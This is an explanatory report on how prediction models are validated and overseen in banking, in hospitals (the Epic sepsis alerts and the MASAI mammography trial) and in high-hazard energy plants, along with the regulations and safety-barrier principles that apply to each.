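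A bank's model checks depend on what the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call effective challenge, which is critical review by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find the model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but can't delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

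Banks also buy models from vendors, who may not let them see the code or the training data. The agencies still advise banks to validate these models and compare their predictions with actual outcomes. A bank can make that comparison without access to the code or data, as long as it keeps good records of its customers.

### Lighter rules, and the argument over them

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for banks, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

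Supporters argue that the checks should match the risk, because a small bank with a few simple models gains little from procedures designed for a bank with hundreds, and documenting low-risk models takes time away from checking riskier ones. Even so, the consultancy Ankura advises small banks to keep an inventory of their models, state what each is for, and validate and monitor them in proportion to the risk. KPMG suggests that banks base the timing of reviews on risk instead of reviewing every model each year.

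American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* explains why regulators issued the 2011 guidance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that badly underestimated how many things could go wrong at once, and too few people were in a position to question them. The article mainly criticizes the lack of guidance for newer AI, but the history applies to older models too.

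The more serious effect may be that examiners can no longer warn banks early. Poor validation usually shows up before the losses do, but examiners must now wait to criticise it until it amounts to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. Large banks still have a strong reason to check their models, since they lose money when borrowers default unexpectedly. That reason is much weaker when the error is profitable, as it was when the online lender overcharged women.

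The UK has kept firmer expectations. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied a policy called SS1/23 since May 2024. The policy covers banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The regulator expects these banks to classify their models by risk, validate them independently and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. It also asks them to consider similar checks for complex rule-based methods that aren't models, which the US guidance leaves out.

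### Zillow's houses

Zillow, a US property-listings company, also ran Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold houses. Zillow was not a bank, so none of this guidance applied to it, but it risked billions of dollars on a model's predictions. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on accurately forecasting house prices three to six months ahead, according to Fortune (2021).

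In the summer of 2021, Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad began to buy fewer houses because prices had become hard to predict, according to the property news site Bisnow. Zillow kept buying until that autumn, when it paused new purchases and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the houses. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated."

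Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it later expected to sell them for. Its home-buying business lost more than $380 million that quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The company was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and said it would cut 25% of its staff.

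The business lost more than $880 million over the whole year, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022). Profits from Zillow's other businesses reduced the company's total loss to $528 million, according to Fortune (2022). The last houses sold faster than planned, and Zillow Group reported smaller losses on them than it had expected. After earlier being too optimistic, its forecasts seem to have become too pessimistic.

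A forecast can be fairly accurate for individual houses and still ruin a business like this. Suppose the model is typically off by 10% on each of 7,000 houses worth $400,000, and the errors are unrelated. Overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out, so the typical error on the total of $2.8 billion is only about $3 million. If the model instead values every house only 5% too high because its estimate of the overall market is too high, the total error is $140 million.

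Sellers make this worse because they can refuse offers that are too low and will probably accept offers that are too high. A company therefore buys a disproportionate share of the houses it overvalues, even if its estimates are right on average. Tests on all houses would miss this, much as tests on accepted borrowers give a misleading picture of all loan applicants.

Outcomes analysis would have revealed Zillow's error only after the company had bought thousands more houses, because nobody can check a six-month forecast until six months have passed. Monitoring could have revealed it sooner if it had tracked the share of owners accepting offers as well as prices, since a sudden rise in that share is a sign that the offers are too generous.

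A review of conceptual soundness before the business grew would have been the check most likely to catch the problem in time. A reviewer would have asked how far off the forecasts could be for all the houses at once, and how many houses Zillow could own before it could no longer afford an error of that size. Effective challenge would also have required someone with the power to limit purchases while the business was still growing. Managers at Opendoor and Offerpad started buying less that summer without having a perfect forecast.

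## How well do medical prediction models work once hospitals use them?

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had the condition a model warned about, so it can check a model much sooner than a lender or a house buyer can. But many hospitals start using models without testing them on their own patients. Results from such tests have varied greatly. One widely used sepsis alert missed two thirds of cases at a large hospital, while a system for reading mammograms helped radiologists find more cancers in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

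### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to a severe infection damages the organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model to spot sepsis early. It used a form of logistic regression to score each patient's record from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score crossed the hospital's threshold, the software alerted staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

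Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts on 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

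An alert is most useful when staff haven't already noticed the problem. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic also said the threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to check many patients. But a higher threshold would have made the model miss more than the two thirds of cases it already missed, and no threshold could have raised its AUC.

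A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, because they were calculated using different definitions of sepsis.

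The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order a blood culture and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so the resulting rise in the score gives them no new information. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when tested on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. If these are ranking scores like the AUC, 53% is barely better than guessing.

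*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total sample of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, which is consistent with Michigan's result. But published AUCs vary widely, from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

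### Epic's second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that were already using it. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

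| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and the new model did better at each. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold, since a score of 14 in Michigan corresponds to 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients as among Oregon's.

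The third and fourth rows differ so much because they count different things. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the third row counts a single high score at any time before sepsis begins as a success, even if it came days earlier. But a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become seriously ill. By that standard, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

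The last row is a reason to be cautious about the 60% sensitivity. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of cases in Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all cases in time.

Testing a model while staff are acting on its alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the patient becomes more likely to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. But the old model was already sending alerts, so the earlier rates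 may have been affected too.

The study didn't measure whether the new model saves lives. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### TREWS and the question of cause

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis detection system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better evidence from use. Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a version that waited for a sign of organ trouble before sending an alert, after which clinicians recorded whether they agreed. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

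By comparison, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which limits how much the alerts could help patients, even if they were accurate.

A 2022 study looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis, out of 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS. The system had flagged all 6,877 before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, or about 19% lower in relative terms.

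*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence by describing the TREWS study as a trial that showed reduced mortality. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and nobody assigned some of them to a fast response. A clinician may respond quickly because the patient has obvious, easily treated sepsis, or because the ward has plenty of staff that night. Either could improve survival even if TREWS had no effect. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using what the records contained.

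Even if fast responses did save lives, the study would not show how many of those lives TREWS saved, because some of the clinicians who responded fastest might have spotted the sepsis without it. To measure the system's effect, researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without it, preferably by assigning wards or hospitals at random.

Only three of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* looked at what happened to patients or their care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show that an alert prevents deaths.

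### A randomised trial of mammography

The strongest evidence for AI in this area comes from breast screening. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

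According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. That difference just missed statistical significance. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the later figures were 6.4 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, and the radiologists with AI support had 44% less reading.

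Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results:

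| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although it may well do so. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89).

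AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 74 extra cancers with about 53,000 women in each group, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found most of the other 60 or so, in which case AI found them earlier, but some might never have caused any harm.

The higher sensitivity can't settle this, because detecting a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity. According to the position paper, the benefit is real, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the next round of screening would be a better test. If AI only found the same cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round.

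MASAI also doesn't show whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure. Its results may not apply in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, because the reduction in radiologists' workload in Sweden came largely from dropping the second reading.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The newer version is probably at least as good, but repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update is impractical.

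### How a device reaches the US market

In the US, software that reads mammograms is a medical device, and its maker needs FDA authorisation to sell it. Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. It can use different technology if this raises no new kinds of safety question and the company's evidence shows that it is as safe and effective. The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one.

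This route does not require a company to test its product prospectively on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). A company might instead run its software on stored scans and compare the results with experts' readings. Such a test can measure sensitivity and specificity well, but it provides little evidence of what radiologists will do with the output, which MASAI measured.

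*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Another 218 had no such study, and for the remaining 180 the public documents didn't make clear whether there was one.

A company that significantly changes a device normally has to submit a new application to the FDA, which is awkward for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

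For example, a plan for mammography software might let a company release a version retrained on images from new scanners, as long as it matches the old version's sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images. Using the software to look for a different disease would need a new application. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates if the test images come from patients similar to those at the hospitals that will use the software.

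### Models outside the device rules

A 2016 law exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's decision without dictating it. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

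In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions to mean that a risk score for a specific disease was a device. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for about four years.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a looser version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The new version drops the statement about risk scores, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a post on a blog about FDA law. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could later decide to enforce them.

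In one of the FDA's examples, the agency won't enforce the rules on a model that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency's briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains that the rules do apply if the same model predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, because a clinician in a hurry has less chance to question the result. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where between "future" and "24 hours" the rules start to apply.

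Sepsis alerts meant for urgent decisions fall under FDA regulation, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers and clinicians in compliance. But the guidance isn't binding, and its tests depend on the software's intended use. Gonzalez and Newberger support lighter rules for low-risk software but worry that, without proper validation, risk scores could harm patients. Hospitals are mostly responsible for validating software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

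### What recalls reveal

Once a device is on sale, a recall is one of the few public signs that something has gone wrong. The maker may take a recalled product off the market or correct it where it is, for instance with a software fix.

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Because one device can have many recalls, the share of devices affected was much smaller, and around 97% had no recall in their first year.

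Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Those from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that listed companies' products are more widely used, so more people can notice a fault.

Ren and colleagues followed their 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, typically after about 15 months:

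| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Unclear | 180 | 7.2% |

Much of the threefold difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues took other features of the devices into account. The recall rate for devices with unclear evidence was then 1.39 times the rate for those with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. They still counted this as a sign of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

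The type of product mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, so it may account for part of their larger result. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing leads to such problems, and they lead to recalls, that adjustment would hide some of the harm from poor testing. Together, the two studies make it likely that untested devices get recalled more often, but neither shows that requiring a clinical study would prevent recalls.

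Low recall rates are also weak evidence that a device works well. Somebody has to notice a fault and report it, which may never happen if hardly anyone uses the device. A single missed cancer also looks much like the mistakes that radiologists make without AI. A company may fix a fault in a routine update without calling it a recall, and a careful company may issue more recalls because it looks harder for problems.

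Neither study covers models that never went through the FDA. The Michigan researchers found out how many sepsis cases Epic's model was missing by comparing its alerts with the hospital's own records. A hospital that doesn't make that comparison may never learn how many cases its model misses.

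## What are learned models trusted to do in oil and gas, power grids and nuclear plants?

The Michigan researchers could compare Epic's alerts with 2,552 cases of sepsis. Energy companies have far fewer cases of the accidents they most want to prevent, since a refinery may run for decades without a major explosion. They can't wait for them to find out whether a model is safe, so they try to limit the damage a wrong output can do.

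Companies in this sector mostly use learned models to analyse data, make forecasts and give advice. In a few plants the models also adjust valves. Companies usually keep them out of emergency shutdown systems.

### From seismic data to valves

Learned models are least likely to cause physical harm in exploration. Geologists look for oil and gas by sending sound waves into the ground and interpreting the echoes. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian oil company, reports that an AI tool lets it interpret ten times as much of this seismic data as before. A wrong interpretation mostly costs money, for example if the company drills a dry well.

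Mistakes in forecasting can cause harm more directly. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so operators need to predict how much power people will use and how much the wind and sun will provide. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) how machine learning can improve forecasts and give control-room staff real-time recommendations. Operators keep power stations in reserve because forecasts are sometimes wrong, but a large enough error could use up the reserve. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, was more cautious after its own trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has great potential but that realizing it will take time.

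Models that predict equipment failure affect what people repair and when. Equinor uses them on more than 700 rotating machines with about 24,000 sensors, according to OE Digital's *Equinor's AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances*. By the company's own estimates, the benefit since 2020 is $120 million, more than a third of the $330 million it credits to AI in its industrial processes over that time.

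Errors in drilling advice can lead even more directly to physical harm. If the pressure in a well is too low, oil and gas can surge up it, and if the pressure is too high, it can fracture the rock. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, list AI tools for planning well operations and for managed pressure drilling, which controls that pressure closely. Most of the AI they see offshore supports human decisions, but some drilling systems have begun to control parts of the work under supervision.

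In closed-loop control, software reads sensors and acts on the readings without waiting for a person. Since January 2024 an AI system has continuously run a crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products, at the Kawasaki refinery of the Japanese company ENEOS (2024). It tracks 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). ENEOS reports in *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the unit has 930 sensors and that the system runs it more stably and efficiently than people did.

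In 2023, the chemical company ENEOS Materials adopted an AI controller for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year. The controller, from the automation company Yokogawa (2023), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. A year of continuous running is good evidence that a controller can handle normal operation, but weaker evidence that it can handle rare emergencies, because none may have occurred in that time.

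Nuclear operators have been the most cautious. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that the industry had little experience of using AI for safety or security, though it was doing a lot of research.

### How predictive maintenance works

With predictive maintenance, a company tries to schedule a pump's repair when its condition calls for it. The alternatives are to service the pump at fixed intervals, which wastes work on healthy pumps, or to wait until it breaks.

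Sensors on the pump continuously measure things such as vibration, temperature and pressure. A model trained on months of readings from when the pump was healthy learns to predict what they should be in given conditions. For example, it might predict a bearing temperature of 70°C from the pump's speed, its load and the weather.

Suppose the sensor reads 76°C and the model's predictions are typically off by 2°C. The software can turn the difference into an anomaly score:

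anomaly score = (measured value − expected value) ÷ typical error = (76 − 70) ÷ 2 = 3

A fixed temperature limit would have to be high enough to allow for heavy load on a hot day, so it might miss a bearing that is too warm on a cool day. The anomaly score can catch it because the expected temperature changes with the conditions.

If the score stays above a threshold, the software alerts an engineer. The engineer checks the other readings and the pump's history, and may then issue a work order for a maintenance crew to inspect or repair the pump. The crew can do the work during a planned stop, before the pump fails.

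The threshold has to be strict because the software makes so many checks. A system that checked 24,000 sensors once an hour would make 576,000 checks a day. If one in 10,000 gave a false alarm, engineers would get about 58 a day. Requiring a high score to last for several hours would remove many of these false alarms but would also delay real warnings.

### Too few failures to test it

The assurance company DNV studied AI in the Norwegian petroleum industry for Havtil. In their report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) point out that companies often have plenty of data from normal running but little from faults and accidents. Developers can train a model of normal behaviour without failure data, but they need some to measure the model's sensitivity.

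Suppose one machine in 100 has a certain serious failure each year. A company with 700 machines would see about seven. If a model warned of six of them, its measured sensitivity would be 86%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to almost 100%. Collecting ten years of failures would give a better estimate, but by then the company would probably have replaced many of the machines and retrained the model, so the estimate would describe a system it no longer had.

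Acting on an alert also makes it harder to check whether the alert was right. If a crew replaces a bearing, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, just as a lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Unlike the lender, the crew can examine the old bearing for damage, but a worn bearing might have lasted another week or another two years.

Developers can add simulated failures to the data. This helps with faults that engineers understand well, but it can't test a model on a kind of failure nobody thought to simulate. Markussen and colleagues also warn that training repeatedly on AI-generated data can make a model useless.

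Developers need to retrain a model as equipment and working conditions change. But if they use recent readings from a pump that is slowly wearing out, the model may learn to treat the wear as normal.

### Layers of protection

Engineers design process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, assuming that the control systems will sometimes fail. If the pressure in a vessel starts to rise, the control system should bring it down. If it doesn't, an alarm prompts an operator to step in. If the operator doesn't act in time, a separate safety system with its own sensors shuts the process down. A mechanical valve may also release the pressure, and keeping people away from the vessel limits the harm if everything else fails.

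Engineers call these independent protection layers, and Havtil calls them barriers. The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. It sorts automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, each level has a permitted range for the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it:

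| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A company can claim much less risk reduction from a control system that wasn't developed to one of these levels. Markussen and colleagues explain that the company has to assume such a system will develop a dangerous, undetected fault more often than once in 10 years. The standards recommend assuming that a barrier a person has to activate reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most.

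If the control system has a dangerous fault once in 10 years and operators catch nine out of ten such faults, an accident would happen about once in 100 years, which is far too often for an explosion. Adding an automatic SIL 2 shutdown would reduce that to once in 10,000 to 100,000 years.

A company may multiply the factors like this only if the layers fail independently. If one faulty sensor feeds both the control system and the operator's screen, it can defeat both at once. A manual override isn't independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

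If a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, are enough to determine whether a process is safe, a separate system can monitor them and shut the process down regardless of what the model does. This arrangement can make a learned controller acceptable even if nobody can show that the model is reliable.

Some operations don't fit this pattern. Many floating drilling rigs use thrusters to stay above their wells and would drift if everything were switched off, so they need a second, independent control system to take over. In other operations no sensor can recognise every dangerous situation, and safety depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Markussen and colleagues expect that in many cases detecting danger will be the main obstacle to using AI safely.

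### Why the shutdown system stays simple

A typical safety function closes a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit. Engineers can read that rule and work out how it could fail. A learned model would add complexity without much benefit, and Markussen and colleagues don't expect petroleum companies to use one in such functions soon.

It would also be very hard to justify under the standards. Engineers can calculate how often hardware components fail, but there is no agreed way to do this for software, so IEC 61508 and similar standards set strict rules for how developers specify, write and check it. If the rules are followed, engineers treat the chance of a dangerous software error as negligible. Markussen and colleagues accept that this simplification is open to criticism, but nobody has a better method.

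The rules suit software that people write to a specification. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so a reviewer can't compare each part of it with a requirement. The three nuclear regulators say no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They recommend using the simplest adequate technology and relying on better understood systems to contain an AI's failures.

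ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, covers AI and functional safety, and DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 covers the assurance of AI-enabled systems in general. Both give developers a method to follow, but a company still has to produce the evidence for its own system, and it is hard to determine how many trials that would take.

Some people in the industry want to go further. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a large oil company in Norway, who thought the biggest risk with AI was not using it and wanted it to monitor safety barriers because it could handle thousands of them automatically.

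The case for using a model alongside the existing protection is stronger. Where only a person can trigger a shutdown today, an AI detector that could also trigger one might catch some emergencies the person misses. Markussen and colleagues think this could happen in the longer term. The detector would have to raise few false alarms, since each one would stop production and put the plant through a shutdown and restart.

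The nuclear regulators give another example in which AI could make people safer. Some workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. If an AI system did the handling, the drop in the workers' radiation dose might far outweigh a small risk of damage to the box.

### Harm from outside the safety system

A model kept out of the safety system can still cause an accident by misleading the people who are supposed to prevent one. In a situation the model was not trained for, there may be no alarm, and its output may look the same as usual. Small errors are especially hard to spot, which matters most if the plant is already running close to its limits.

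According to the nuclear regulators, reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and notice when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network. If an operator relies on a model's advice to judge whether the process is safe, it may be too generous to assume that the operator reduces the risk from the model's mistakes by even a factor of 10.

A maintenance model can also weaken the safety system itself. Markussen and colleagues worry that companies will use such models to justify testing equipment less often. A shutdown valve may sit unused for months, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. On average it stays hidden for about half the time between tests, which gives a simple approximation:

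probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a valve develops a dangerous fault once in 100 years. With a test every year, the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5%, which is within SIL 2. With a test every three years, the same valve has a probability of 1.5%, which is only SIL 1 and gives the plant a third of the protection.

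A model can make a plant rely on its safety system more often without changing that system. In an example from the nuclear regulators, an AI system analyses a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and some of these stops force the reactor to shut down too. If the safety system has to act three times a year instead of once, it has three times as many chances to fail.

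A risk assessment could easily miss this, because a turbine model seems to have little to do with reactor safety. A refinery controller could have the same effect if it saved money by running closer to the pressure at which the safety system activates. Markussen and colleagues therefore advise developers to train controllers to stay well away from such limits.

### What regulators and assurers have found

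Norway covers offshore AI under its general safety rules rather than separate ones. These rules set out the results companies must achieve and mostly leave the choice of technology to them. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to the industry, says the rules apply equally to AI. DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries* agrees that the rules are sufficient, as long as companies apply them correctly.

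Havtil's audits give reason to doubt that companies always do. Before using new technology, a company has to qualify it, which means showing that it meets the safety requirements. Lootz and colleagues met developers and managers who didn't know about this requirement. They also found that projects sometimes consulted users late, or asked them mainly about normal operation instead of emergencies. Many developers and managers said their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to step in. But some AI developers understood major accidents well and were keen to qualify their systems properly.

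In February 2026, after an audit, Havtil formally ordered the oil company Vår Energi to set criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technology, and to meet them before using the systems. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) describes serious breaches of the regulations. It refers to "automated" systems, which may or may not include learned models, but the duty to qualify them is the same either way.

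DNV has since argued that unpredictable interactions between people and AI are the greatest threat AI poses to offshore safety, because they are harder to detect than cyberattacks or equipment failures. Grant reports in *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI* that DNV wants companies to study specific uses and manage their risks throughout a system's life. Few incidents have been recorded, so this ranking must rest mainly on judgement. DNV sells assurance services and benefits if companies take its advice, but Havtil has no such interest, and its audits found the same weakness.

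In a 2025 DNV survey of 1,160 companies, also reported by Grant, 60% said they would use AI-driven applications in their operations in the coming year, up from 47% in 2024. Actual use may lag behind these plans. OE Digital's *DNV Calls for Stronger AI Assurance in Energy Grids* (2026) reports that a DNV position paper on energy networks found many AI systems were still at the pilot stage because of worries about data quality, governance and how models behave.

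Safety rules also leave out the harm caused by interrupted supply. Norway is the EU's most important gas supplier, but Havtil's rules contain little about systems that matter only for keeping production going. A model that wrongly stopped a gas field might leave customers short of fuel without endangering anyone on the platform. EU law on AI treats some energy systems as critical infrastructure, which may partly fill this gap.

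### No reported incidents

By 2025 the regulator Havtil had received no reports of incidents involving AI and had investigated none. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* explains that nobody had set criteria for reporting such incidents, and that Havtil had not seen companies record them systematically. The lack of reports therefore does not show whether AI had caused any incidents.

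Even a company that wanted to report an incident might not recognise AI's part in it. Suppose a model scores a worn seal as healthy, the crew postpones the repair and gas leaks out. The company would report a gas leak, and its investigators might blame poor maintenance. To identify the model's role, they would need to know what score it gave the seal, when, and who relied on that score. Many companies may not keep those records for a tool that only gives advice.

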